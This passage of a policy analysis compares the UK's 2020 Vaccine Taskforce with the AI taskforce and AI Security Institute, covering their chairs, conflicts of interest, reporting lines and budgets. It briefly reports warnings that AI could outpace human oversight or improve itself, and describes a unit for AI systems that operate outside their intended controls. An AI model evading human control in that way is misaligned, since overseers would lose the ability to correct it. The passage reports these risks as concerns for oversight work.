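The Government Digital Service, which began in the Cabinet Office in 2011 and called itself a startup, moved away from the centre of government. Starmer's government moved it to DSIT in 2024, and Burnham's then moved it to the culture department. Angela Hilton, who once led product work there, wrote that its staff had belonged to three departments in three years. She said that each move took time, cost money and "massively impacts delivery". The Institute's researchers had moved only once, and to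 a more powerful office, but her complaint applies to them too.

The Institute's main gain was a shorter reporting chain to the Prime Minister. The Technology Secretary no longer stood between them, and the OPMC existed to serve the Prime Minister, but this did not give the Institute a direct line to him. In its release of 24 July, the UK government announced only that "responsibility" for the Institute would move to the OPMC. It promised direct reporting to the Prime Minister only for the chair of the new AI Taskforce.

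### The 2026 AI Taskforce

The UK government cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for the 2023 AI Taskforce, saying it had shown what could be done by "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister".

The senior posts were announced in stages. The July release covered the ministers, the chair and the Cabinet Secretary. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported Ollie Ilott's appointment on 10 August, and Leung's role followed in September.

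| Person | Position | Part in the 2026 AI Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Vallance | Former science minister | Chairs it and reports directly to the Prime Minister |
| Kanishka Narayan | AI minister, who attends cabinet | Leads it as minister; the taskforce reports to him |
| Antonia Romeo | Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant | The taskforce also reports to her |
| Ollie Ilott | Director general | Leads it as an official |
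| Louise Haigh | First Secretary of State, a senior cabinet post | Hosts it in the OPMC |
| Jade Leung | Vice-chair of the Institute | Advises it on security |

This arrangement is closer to the 2020 structure than the 2023 AI taskforce's was. The chair reports only to the Prime Minister, and the staff have a separate reporting line. That line is also stronger than the one Bingham's officials had, which ended with the accounting officer of one department, who could not tell another department what to do. Romeo is better placed to settle disputes between departments, and Narayan can raise them in cabinet.

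It is less clear who decides. In 2020 Bingham set the strategy and the senior responsible owner delivered it. In 2026 Vallance chairs the taskforce, while Narayan leads it as a minister and Ilott leads it as an official. If Vallance and Narayan disagree about, say, which public service should adopt AI first, Vallance can take his case directly to Burnham, but Narayan can do much the same because he attends cabinet. Bingham's line to Johnson was valuable partly because few of the people who might have obstructed her had such good access to him.

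The government also obscured its own precedent by crediting Vallance with "leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce". He helped to found the taskforce and led its short-lived first version, but Bingham had the direct line to the Prime Minister that Burnham's government held up as the lesson. That line began only when her version of the taskforce replaced his.

None of this makes Vallance a poor choice. He saw both versions of the Vaccine Taskforce up close, and he has since been a minister, which Bingham never was. Ilott and Leung ran the Institute in its first year, which gives them experience of the later model.

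The 2026 AI Taskforce could also repeat the main weakness of 2020, when the vaccine buyers worked for months without a regular seat for the people who would give the injections. The AI Taskforce is responsible for getting public services to use AI, but the Government Digital Service, which coordinates departments' digital work, now belongs to another department. Vallance can avoid the same problem by involving the digital specialists early, and his time on the Vaccine Taskforce's advisory board should have shown him why he might want to.

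### The letter of 29 November 2026

The Institute's access to Burnham became public at the end of November. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. On Sunday he received a four-page letter from the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. On Monday afternoon he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, mostly chairs of other Commons committees, that questions the Prime Minister a few times a year.

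Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the passages Burnham read out, the directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

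The press reported other parts of the letter. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted the directors' view that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". They saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported the Institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months with newer models, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster.

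Burnham's version was a little firmer than his advisers'. After reading the first passage, he told MPs that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment on it. He also told the committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". But he read out both of the directors' statements of uncertainty, and he had Number 10 publish the whole letter that afternoon, so the public could compare his account with the letter itself.

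The letter had quick results. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, reports that Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also announced four principles for an international agreement: people should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about its risks, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good. The Institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, in Miami. Burnham also wrote to the MPs who had questioned him, and Number 10 published his two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) that evening.

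The Institute can reach the Prime Minister within a day, and he will act on what it tells him. Burnham said his intervention had come partly from the Institute and partly from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. He called the Institute "a global asset" and credited Sunak with establishing it. Although the Institute lacked the promise of direct reporting that Vallance received, the Prime Minister read its advice aloud in Parliament. In 2020, by contrast, Bingham had a formal line to the Prime Minister and used it sparingly.

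One letter in an emergency is weak evidence of regular access. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July, and a Prime Minister's interest can fade as quickly as it grows. The cabinet committee may prove more durable, because such committees meet under their own agenda and bring the relevant ministers together. Much will depend on whether the Institute's directors regularly attend. When *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was posted on the Institute's website, the foot of the page still placed the Institute in DSIT, four months after Burnham announced that department's abolition. The page was probably just out of date, but the formal arrangements had clearly received less attention than the letter.

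Access to the Prime Minister may matter more to the Institute than it did to the Vaccine Taskforce, which had contracts to offer. When the Institute wants a company's cooperation, it helps if the Prime Minister rings the chief executive and asks for openness with his experts, though how much it helps is uncertain. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP on the Liaison Committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would accept the four principles. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories were worried and had told him that intervention was needed, which is encouraging but well short of a commitment to hand anything over.

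Parliament found it harder to reach the Institute than the Institute did to reach Burnham. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), which Byrne chairs, asked to meet the Institute. On 7 September it wrote to de Zoete to complain that its request had been confirmed only that week, after almost two months. The break-up of DSIT and Parliament's summer recess both happened during that time, so the delay may have been exceptional.

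## A chair from outside government

A senior official normally runs a unit inside a department, managing its staff and answering for its spending, and the unit has no chair. The Vaccine Taskforce and the 2023 AI taskforce both had senior officials, but ministers also gave each a chair from the relevant industry, because few people in government knew that industry well.

A good outside chair knows which companies matter and can ring the people who run them. Specialists who would ignore a civil service advertisement may join because they know the chair or respect the chair's work. The chair can also be blunt with officials because they have a career elsewhere to return to. But because the chair is not a civil servant, they cannot commit public money or formally manage civil servants. They need officials who will turn their advice into contracts and instructions, and a minister who will step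 in if the officials don't.

### Bingham's appointment

Bingham knew biotechnology well, but vaccines were not her speciality. She had studied biochemistry at Oxford and spent about 30 years in venture capital, building and investing in companies that developed new drugs. In her written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, she said she did not invest in preventive vaccines. But she was used to backing experimental drugs, most of which fail, and she knew people who understood vaccines.

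She came into government through Vallance's advisory board. By her account, Alex Jones, the BEIS official who led the taskforce's first team, put her name on the list of possible members, and Vallance approved it. He had known her since 2006, when he was leading research and development at GlaxoSmithKline. On 5 May 2020 Hancock asked her, at Johnson's request, to become full-time chair of a revised taskforce led by industry experts. The offer surprised her. She consulted her family and several experts, including Vallance, and accepted the next day.

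There was no open competition for the role. Bingham understood that officials had reviewed a broad list of names and that Johnson had largely made the decision himself. She and Johnson had been at university together, and his sister Rachel, who had been in Bingham's year at school, is married to Bingham's mother's first cousin. Bingham's husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister at the time.

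It was reasonable to ask whether Johnson had picked Bingham just because he knew her. She said in her statement that they were not very close and that she had never been political. A better answer is that a BEIS official had invited her onto the advisory board five weeks earlier because of her professional experience. That does not prove she was the best candidate for chair. Testing that would have required a competition, which would have taken time.

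### Her six conditions

Bingham accepted the job on conditions, and counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry went through each of them with her. Two of them, that she report directly to Johnson and that the taskforce be based in BEIS, determined the taskforce's place in government.

She also asked for rapid decisions. She told the inquiry that she had never worked with government, "but the one thing you know about government is it's incredibly slow".

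Her request for a dedicated budget, with timelines, had the same purpose. She expected that without one she would have to take each proposal to several departments and then to the Treasury, that the Treasury would refuse it, and that she would have to start again. A budget would set money aside in advance for the contracts her steering group recommended, though she could not spend it herself. She called this condition essential to the taskforce's work.

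The fifth condition was a term of only six months. SV Health Investors, the firm where she was a managing partner, had just raised a new fund. She was a "key person" in it, which meant the investors could suspend the fund if she was not there to help run it. She was working for the government unpaid, which she could afford, but her colleagues depended on the fund.

Finally, she asked to approve all communications in advance because she was worried about leaks. Ministers and their press officers normally decide what a department announces and when, so this was a large concession to an outsider.

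Bingham could make these demands because she did not need the job and the government wanted her in place quickly. A civil servant moving to the same post would have had much less room to bargain.

However, Bingham told the inquiry that the taskforce had succeeded only "very modestly" in preparing Britain for future pandemics, the third of Johnson's goals. Her team had left plans and recommendations, she said, but the government had no coherent leadership to carry them out. She was partly right to blame the government, but a chair who leaves after a few months can't do much to protect a long-term plan.

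### The chair's counterpart in the civil service

The Cabinet Secretary, Mark Sedwill, chose Nick Elliott as the taskforce's director general at the same time. Elliott had been in the army and had worked for Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, before moving to the Ministry of Defence. Bingham appointed the industry experts, while Elliott built the team that dealt with the rest of government and made sure everything the taskforce did was legally and procedurally correct.

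In her first weeks, Bingham discovered that BEIS officials had asked a management consultancy to survey the vaccines in development and recommend which ones to buy. According to her statement, the firm had no specialist expertise in discovering, developing or making vaccines. She told Elliott that the taskforce could not outsource this work to people without the right knowledge and relationships, and a team under Dix took it over.

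Dix himself was one of her useful contacts. She had backed him as chief executive of two biotechnology companies, and in early May he got in touch and offered to volunteer. He then quickly recruited the experts who assessed the vaccines.

Bingham agreed with counsel that the civil servants on her team had been very good at contracting, project management and diplomacy. By the end of her term, more than 150 people were working across the taskforce. The eleven members of her steering group, including Bingham and Elliott, each had a defined task and the freedom to build a team for it.

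### A fund that could not trade

Before confirming the appointment, the health department examined Bingham's companies and funds for possible conflicts of interest, and the Cabinet Office approved the results. She also completed a detailed declaration for BEIS, which she updated during her term. She left several boards and committees, partly to free up her time. As far as she knew, everyone else on the taskforce went through the same review.

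She also agreed that no fund managed by SV would invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she was chair. This created a problem for International Biotechnology Trust, a publicly traded fund managed by SV. SV stopped the trust from buying or selling vaccine shares during 2020 and for a year after Bingham left the taskforce.

Investors judged the trust against an index of biotechnology companies listed on Nasdaq. Vaccine companies made up a significant part of that index, and their shares rose enormously during the pandemic. The trust could not trade those shares, so it could not keep its holdings in line with the index. Its investors bore part of the financial cost of Bingham's public service, although they had no say in her decision to take the job.

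### Hogarth's appointment

When the UK government announced Hogarth as chair of the AI taskforce in June 2023, it cited his "strong commercial experience and connections across the AI sector". He had founded Plural, a venture capital fund, and was a visiting professor at University College London. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) reported that he had invested in more than 50 AI companies. Like Bingham, he worked unpaid, and he called the job a "critical public service".

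The government offered Hogarth weaker versions of some of Bingham's conditions, such as the reporting line he shared with the Technology Secretary, but his term was much longer than hers. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists three consecutive appointments as chair: from 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024, then to 9 February 2025, and then to 9 December 2025. Each was a direct ministerial appointment, which DSIT (2024) describes as an appointment to a "non-statutory office", usually for a short-term, advisory role. No Act of Parliament created the post, so ministers could narrow it or leave it empty without asking Parliament.

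Hogarth had also already taken a public position on AI. In April 2023 he wrote a widely read Financial Times essay about companies racing to build "God-like" AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. He wrote that, in the worst case, the race could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He told TIME that he had begun to feel uncomfortable because AI founders told him things about the direction of the technology that the public could not yet see.

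The chair might hire people who shared his views, and they might then find the dangers they expected. But he might also go easy on companies he had backed as an investor.

The first worry is hard to dismiss, but Hogarth's early choices count against it. Although his essay had warned about superintelligence, the taskforce began with nearer risks such as cyberattacks. The Institute later released its testing software, Inspect, so outside researchers could use and improve it. Other people can therefore repeat at least some of the Institute's tests. The essay may also have helped with recruitment, because researchers who were worried about AI knew Hogarth took the problem seriously.

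### Shares in the companies he would test

Hogarth's appointment required formal safeguards because he owned shares in Anthropic, one of the three companies that had promised the taskforce early access to their models. Without those safeguards, he could have profited from a company whose models his own staff would be testing.

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote to DSIT in September 2023 asking how it was handling the taskforce chair's conflicts of interest. Munby (2023), the department's permanent secretary, replied on 19 October that she had fully reviewed his interests and that she and the chair had signed a joint statement of agreed measures. She refused to publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each of his holdings, which suggests that some of the work was unfinished four months after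 his appointment and two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit.

DSIT published a declaration of Hogarth's interests a year later, in October 2024. The version updated in February 2025 explains the agreement. Four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, the AI safety company Conjecture, and Lakera, which makes security tools for AI systems. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and in Faculty, a British AI company outside the taskforce's scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares.

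Under the agreement, Hogarth sold his shares at a price calculated for June 2023, when he became chair, whatever they were worth at the time of sale. Even if a sale took months, he could not gain from anything that happened to the company after his appointment, including anything the taskforce did.

He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share the taskforce's confidential information with his outside businesses. He continued to work at Plural but took no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the Institute's scope. The agreement made an exception for cases where he was only a passive minority investor in a shared fund.

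Bingham's agreement was stricter on this point. It barred her whole firm from investing in COVID-19 vaccine companies, while Hogarth's partners could still invest in AI companies without him. The agreements differed because SV could give up one kind of investment for a year or two, but a ban on AI would have cut a technology fund off from much of its market for as long as Hogarth was chair. The looser arrangement relied more on Hogarth to keep his two jobs apart.

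MPs raised a similar problem in 2026 about Matt Clifford, another technology investor. He chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) listed him that January as vice-chair of the Institute's external advisory board. He later took a global lobbying job at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA.

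Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by stepping back from particular decisions. Her question is fair to ask about Hogarth's arrangement too, although he sold his Anthropic shares, whereas Clifford went to work for the company.

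### From the chair to the directors

At first Hogarth was the public face of the AI taskforce. In a UK government progress report from February 2024, he was still introducing new research leaders, including Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford.

By 2025 the chair's job took very little time. A minister's written answer to Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2025), gave the time commitment for Hogarth's last term as ten days a year. The department expected 26 days a year from Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report. Bingham had worked full time. Someone who gives ten days a year can advise and make introductions, but cannot lead an organisation of about 200 people.

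Ollie Ilott, the Institute's founding director, had run the Prime Minister's private office, set up the government's COVID strategy team and worked as a Brexit negotiator, according to AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*. Hogarth supplied the contacts in the AI industry, and Ilott could supply those in Whitehall, rather as Elliott had for Bingham.

Adam Beaumont became interim director in September 2025, replacing Ilott, who had just become DSIT's interim director general for AI. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer said in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that the appointment seemed to cement the Institute's focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, went further and called it a step away from safety. That reading probably puts too much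 weight on one temporary appointment. Beaumont said he wanted the Institute to become "a lasting authority on AI security", and it continued to study whether AI systems behave as their developers intend.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a permanent director. *Director AISI* described the director and the chief research officer as "equal co-leaders". The director would run policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer would set the scientific direction. The director would also advise ministers, represent Britain abroad and secure the cooperation of leading AI companies.

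An outside chair might have expected to do much of that work, but the advertisement did not mention a chair. Ilott, by then the director general responsible for AI, held the briefing for applicants, and his office was the contact for anyone who wanted to discuss the post.

The department expected the new director to stay for at least three years but could not require it. The Institute was less than three years old and about to appoint its third director.

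### An investor in the director's post

The new director, Henry de Zoete, had a background much like an outside chair's. He founded Look After My Bills, which helped people save money on household bills, and described himself as an "angel investor in over a hundred start-ups", meaning he put his own money into them. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) announced his appointment in August and credited him with a key role in setting up the Institute. Beaumont returned to GCHQ.

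De Zoete, however, had worked in government before. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, traced his career from special adviser to Michael Gove, then Education Secretary, through the Vote Leave campaign to a civil service post as Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024. In March 2026 he became a part-time adviser on AI and investment at DSIT. The department said it had followed the recruitment rules but would not say whether it had advertised the job or considered anyone else.

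De Zoete's appointment as director dealt with the main weakness of an outside chair. He has contacts in the technology industry and, as a senior official, can manage staff. But an investor who runs the Institute every day has more influence over its work than one who chairs it for ten days a year. The Lords committee's questions about Hogarth's shares therefore matter at least as much for de Zoete's.

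Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer at the same time, is a career civil servant. His official biography, the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce before it became the Institute, though UKTN presented him as a new arrival. He later led its research and evaluation teams. By the end of November the Institute was calling both men its "Directors". This may mean that Burnikell had become joint head, or only that he held the civil service rank of director.

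### A vice-chair without a named chair

Leung's move to vice-chair in September 2026 also reversed the original idea of an outside chair. Hogarth had come from industry to advise an organisation he did not yet know, whereas Leung, who had once led a team at OpenAI, had already helped build the Institute.

Jade Leung had already taken over part of the chair's role. When she became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025, the government said that she would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). It had promised Hogarth the same arrangement two years earlier.

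The Cabinet Office said Leung would provide strategic advice as vice-chair. Her title suggests a more senior position than Clifford's, since he was vice-chair only of the advisory board. It also implies that the Institute has or intends to have a chair, but the announcement did not name one.

It is unclear whether Hogarth still chairs the AI Security Institute. Murray's answer of December 2025 listed his appointment among those that had ended, but in June 2026 the Institute's website still described him as "Our Chair". Ministers may have extended his term without publicising it, or the Institute may not have updated the page. If the post is vacant, the practical loss is probably small, since Hogarth's final term required little of his time.

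Patrick Vallance, the chair of the 2026 AI Taskforce, is a prominent government insider. He said the government was sending a "clear signal" about its commitment to the opportunities of AI, science and technology (Civil Service World, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, 2026). After his years as an adviser and minister, he understands Whitehall far better than Bingham or Hogarth did when they started, but he will have to find people who know the AI industry as well as Dix knew vaccines.

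## Money and the speed of spending decisions

Neither Bingham nor Hogarth could commit public money, so each depended on how quickly other people approved spending. In 2020 the government gave BEIS billions of pounds for vaccines and changed the department's approval rules so that officials and ministers could decide faster. In 2023 it announced £100 million for the AI taskforce and described the taskforce's authority only in general terms.

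### From recommendation to signed contract

Bingham's steering group could only recommend vaccine purchases, as she told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Once the programme board had agreed to a purchase, BEIS officials had to write a full business case setting out the expected costs, benefits and risks. The accounting officer then had to assess whether the spending was proper and good value for money.

The government kept both steps, although officials had little firm evidence. According to the National Audit Office, BEIS calculated in June 2020 that the chance of developing a successful vaccine, delivering it on schedule and deploying it in Britain was between 26% and 77%.

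What happened next depended on the price. The table compares BEIS's usual rules with the ones the government introduced for the Vaccine Taskforce.

| | Usual BEIS rules | Vaccine Taskforce rules |
|---|---|---|
| A director general can approve | Up to £20 million | Up to £50 million |
| Medium-sized investments | Up to £70 million: Projects and Investments Committee, then ministers | Up to £150 million: Investment Panel, then ministers |
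| Largest investments | Above £70 million: Projects and Investments Committee, the Treasury and ministers | Above £150 million: Projects and Investments Committee, then Ministerial Panel |
| Cabinet Office must approve commercial deals | Above £10 million | Above £50 million |
| Typical time for a decision | Four weeks | Seven to nine days |

The new Investment Panel consisted of senior officials from across the centre of government. Those from the Treasury and the Cabinet Office had delegated authority to approve investments on behalf of their departments, so BEIS did not have to seek approval from each department in turn. By 8 December 2020 the panel had met three times and considered proposals worth £165 million.

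An order for 60 million doses would have cost too much for this panel to approve. It would have gone to BEIS's existing Projects and Investments Committee, which could recommend full approval, conditional approval, a later review or cancellation. It would then have gone to the new Ministerial Panel, made up of the Business Secretary, the Health Secretary, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury (the minister in charge of public spending) and a Cabinet Office minister.

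Bingham had feared having to seek approval from one department after another. The Ministerial Panel spared her this by bringing the people who could refuse approval into the same meeting, where they kept the power to refuse. By 8 December the panel had met six times and approved every vaccine contract.

### Which changes made the difference

The higher spending limits did little for the vaccine contracts. The Treasury raised its limit only in September 2020, after BEIS had signed its largest order, with AstraZeneca, in August. Vaccine contracts signed after September still exceeded the new limit. The five contracts BEIS had signed by December cost an average of £580 million, almost twice the £294 million it had expected to pay for each vaccine.

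The new limits helped more with smaller projects, such as factories and equipment. For example, BEIS committed £127 million to buying, converting and running a manufacturing centre. An investment of that size needed separate Treasury approval under the old rules but could go to the Investment Panel under the new ones.

The faster committee and the single meeting of ministers sped up decisions on the vaccine contracts. BEIS had already shortened its committee's timetable for projects connected with leaving the European Union, so its officials knew the method. The change saved about three weeks on each decision.

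Even a few weeks' delay could matter because the government was competing with other countries for the first doses. It expected a shortage, so it negotiated some form of priority access in four of its five contracts. BEIS signed the Pfizer contract in October, and the regulator approved the vaccine on 2 December. Waiting another three weeks would have used up much of that interval, and Britain might have lost its place in the queue.

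This is only a reasonable guess about what would have happened. The National Audit Office's evidence shows that decisions became faster. It did not assess whether the contracts were good value for money, so its evidence does not show that the decisions improved.

Some of the quick decisions achieved little. In May 2020 BEIS announced £93 million to expand a vaccine manufacturing centre and finish it a year early. By August it was clear that the centre would be fully operational only two or three months early. BEIS also announced £38 million for a temporary factory to make 40 million doses by the end of the year, then found it did not need one. It committed only £9 million of this, for staff training and equipment.

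When manufacturing plans changed, the Treasury allowed BEIS to move the money set aside for them to other purposes, including vaccine contracts. This flexibility probably helped as much as the higher limits. A department that has to commit money before it knows what it needs will get some of its plans wrong, and it can afford more mistakes if it can reuse the money left over.

### A budget that arrived late

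Bingham had asked for a dedicated budget when she took the job in May 2020. BEIS submitted a business case for £5.2 billion in June, but the Treasury did not approve it until September, after the government had signed the AstraZeneca contract. That month, BEIS warned that it might exceed the budget if every vaccine succeeded. In November the Treasury raised the budget to £6.1 billion, and BEIS found another £99 million for manufacturing, which brought the programme to £6.2 billion.

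The Treasury still set conditions. It did not approve a further £300 million for manufacturing antibody treatments, which BEIS had requested in the original business case, although the programme's later budget included £566 million for antibody work. It also required BEIS to use the approved money only for activities up to the financial year 2022-23.

The time limit suited a temporary taskforce whose main job was to buy vaccines quickly. However, it also excluded longer-term plans for manufacturing capacity, which the taskforce needed for its third goal of preparing Britain for future pandemics. The taskforce made only modest progress on that goal, and the time limit probably contributed to this.

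The health department, which had to pay for vaccinating people in England, waited longer for Treasury approval. When vaccination began on 8 December, the Treasury had not fully approved the department's £4.8 billion budget for the campaign. It had released £656 million early, some for technology and public communications and the rest for deployment costs in 2020. The Treasury could therefore act quickly for the department too when a payment was urgent, but the special rules applied to the taskforce's purchases, not the whole vaccination programme.

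### A small team with billions to direct

Vaccines accounted for £4.8 billion of the £6.2 billion. The rest included £519 million for manufacturing, £217 million for clinical trials, and money for antibody work. BEIS expected to spend only £91 million on running the taskforce up to 2022-23. That had to cover staff, temporary workers and consultants, with £13 million a year reserved for legal and professional services.

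BEIS expected to spend about £67 on vaccines and the work around them for every pound it spent on running the Vaccine Taskforce. The taskforce employed a fairly small group of experts to advise on a very large set of purchases, so it would have been worth paying a lot for their advice if it improved those purchases even slightly.

The AI taskforce's £100 million was slightly more than the Vaccine Taskforce's running costs and about 1.6% of the cost of the Vaccine Taskforce's whole programme. The government had matched the cost of the vaccine experts but not the budget they advised on. With the same ratio of investment to running costs, an AI team that cost £100 million to run would have had roughly £6.7 billion to invest.

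The government chose the sum of £100 million in April 2023, when it still expected the AI taskforce to invest in AI infrastructure and buy AI for public services. That was very little money for that job. But the taskforce then became mainly a research team, with no equivalent of a vaccine to order, and £6.7 billion would have been far more than it could use. The smaller budget was therefore not necessarily a mistake.

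### What the £100 million was for

When the UK government announced £100 million for the AI taskforce, it called the money "initial start-up funding" and did not say how long it was meant to last, so the comparison with 2020 is inexact. The Vaccine Taskforce's £91 million covered three financial years, or about £30 million a year. The AI taskforce was well funded for a new research team if it had £100 million for one year, but if the money had to last four years, the two teams cost about the same per year.

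The government also did not divide the £100 million between salaries, computing, research contracts and purchases. Its stated plan for infrastructure and public service procurement is a poor guide to where the money went, because the taskforce had postponed most of that work by September. Since the £100 million figure comes from an announcement, it is safest to treat it as the amount ministers made available rather than what the taskforce spent.

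The largest sum in the April announcement, around £900 million, was separate from the taskforce's own funding. The government had already set it aside for an "exascale" supercomputer, capable of at least a billion billion calculations a second, and for the AI Research Resource, a set of powerful computers for researchers. It said the taskforce would play "a crucial role" in making sure the country invested this money strategically.

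Advising on computing was the part of the plan for the AI taskforce that most resembled Bingham's job, because a small group of experts would influence a budget nine times the size of their own without the power to spend it. But Bingham's steering group sent its recommendations to a programme board that existed to act on them, and the contracts then had a known route through BEIS, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. The April announcement described no such route for the AI taskforce's advice.

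### What "delegated authority" could have meant

In June 2023 ministers promised that the AI taskforce would have the same delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce. Under that authority, in 2020, BEIS could commit up to £150 million to one investment without Treasury approval, and the officials on its Investment Panel could approve a proposal on behalf of their departments. The committee for larger investments worked to a timetable of seven to nine days.

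Ministers did not mention a spending limit, a panel or a timetable when they announced the AI taskforce's money in April or when they appointed Hogarth in June. In September the taskforce said it was under the same Treasury controls as the rest of government. This does not show whether it had special spending arrangements, because the Vaccine Taskforce was also under Treasury controls but had higher limits and quicker decisions. DSIT could have had a similar arrangement for AI, but the phrase "delegated authority" is weak evidence that it did.

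A higher limit on spending without Treasury approval would have made little difference to the AI taskforce. If DSIT had BEIS's usual limits, it would have needed approval only for single investments above £70 million, which a research team with £100 million in total would rarely make.

The other rules could have caused more trouble. A large order for computing time could exceed the Cabinet Office's usual £10 million limit, and a government laboratory for testing AI models was probably novel enough to need the Treasury's approval whatever it cost. The Investment Panel was probably the most useful thing for the AI taskforce to copy from 2020, since its members could give a quick answer on behalf of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office on fairly small sums.

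### The Institute's budget

By 2025 the Institute had a more predictable source of money. In that year's Spending Review, the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years and gave DSIT £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The Institute's share was £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covered the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, so the Institute would receive an average of £60 million a year.

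The Institute costs about twice as much to run each year as the Vaccine Taskforce did, before allowing for inflation. The Vaccine Taskforce's running costs paid for people to decide what the government should buy, and the purchases that followed were the most expensive part of its work. The Institute's researchers carry out the tests themselves, so their salaries and equipment make up most of the cost of the work.

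The four-year settlement also let the Institute plan research that would take several years. The Vaccine Taskforce could never plan that far ahead, because the Treasury had refused to fund BEIS's vaccine plans beyond 2022-23. A later government could still change the Institute's figures, since one Spending Review does not bind the next.

Public money beyond the Institute's budget also supports this kind of research. DSIT (2026) reported that Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, had opened in July 2025, and the Spending Review funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. These computers have their own budgets, so any time the Institute's researchers spend on them would come on top of the £60 million a year. Comparing budgets alone would then understate the resources behind their work.

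The Institute also awards research grants. In March 2025 the UK government launched its first Challenge Fund, worth £5 million, for research into problems such as the misuse of AI and the failure of critical systems. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* put the maximum grant at £200,000, enough for 25 projects if each receives the full amount.

A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, followed in July. It funds research into alignment, which means making AI systems act in people's interests and behave as their designers intended. The UK government said that the project had more than £15 million in funding and that the Institute would lead it with an international coalition, including Canada's AI safety institute, so some of the money may have come from partners.

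Grants are a sensible use of a small budget. They let the Institute support university researchers who do not want to become civil servants, without having to keep paying them after a project ends. The Vaccine Taskforce similarly paid for clinical trials run by other organisations, but its £217 million for trials was roughly ten times the combined value of the two AI funds.

### The October 2026 Budget

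The Chancellor, John Healey, announced the Institute's next funding increase, an "additional £120 million investment", on 24 October 2026, four days before his first Budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money was for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards to reduce their risks.

The additional £120 million was equal to half the Institute's allocation from the 2025 Spending Review. The entry for the Institute did not give a period, so the effect on its annual budget is uncertain. If the new money covers the same four years as the earlier allocation, the average rises from £60 million a year to £90 million. If the Institute receives it over the three financial years after 2026-27, its budget in those years would be about £100 million, the same as the AI taskforce's initial funding.

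The same Budget also funded closely related work at other organisations. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the full AI package at more than £700 million, including £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. A separate centre will receive £70 million to look for weaknesses in the computer systems behind critical infrastructure, and £60 million will go towards using AI in Britain's cyber defences.

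Bingham had complained to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that pandemic preparations were funded this way, through well-meaning strategies that were "itsy bitsy", with a bit of money here and there and nobody to bring the work together. Her criticism may not apply to AI, because the Institute is much larger than most of the new units and each has a fairly distinct job. But the Institute studies AI systems that escape human control, and one of the new units will respond when they do, so each will need to know what the other has found.

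### Buying resumes elsewhere

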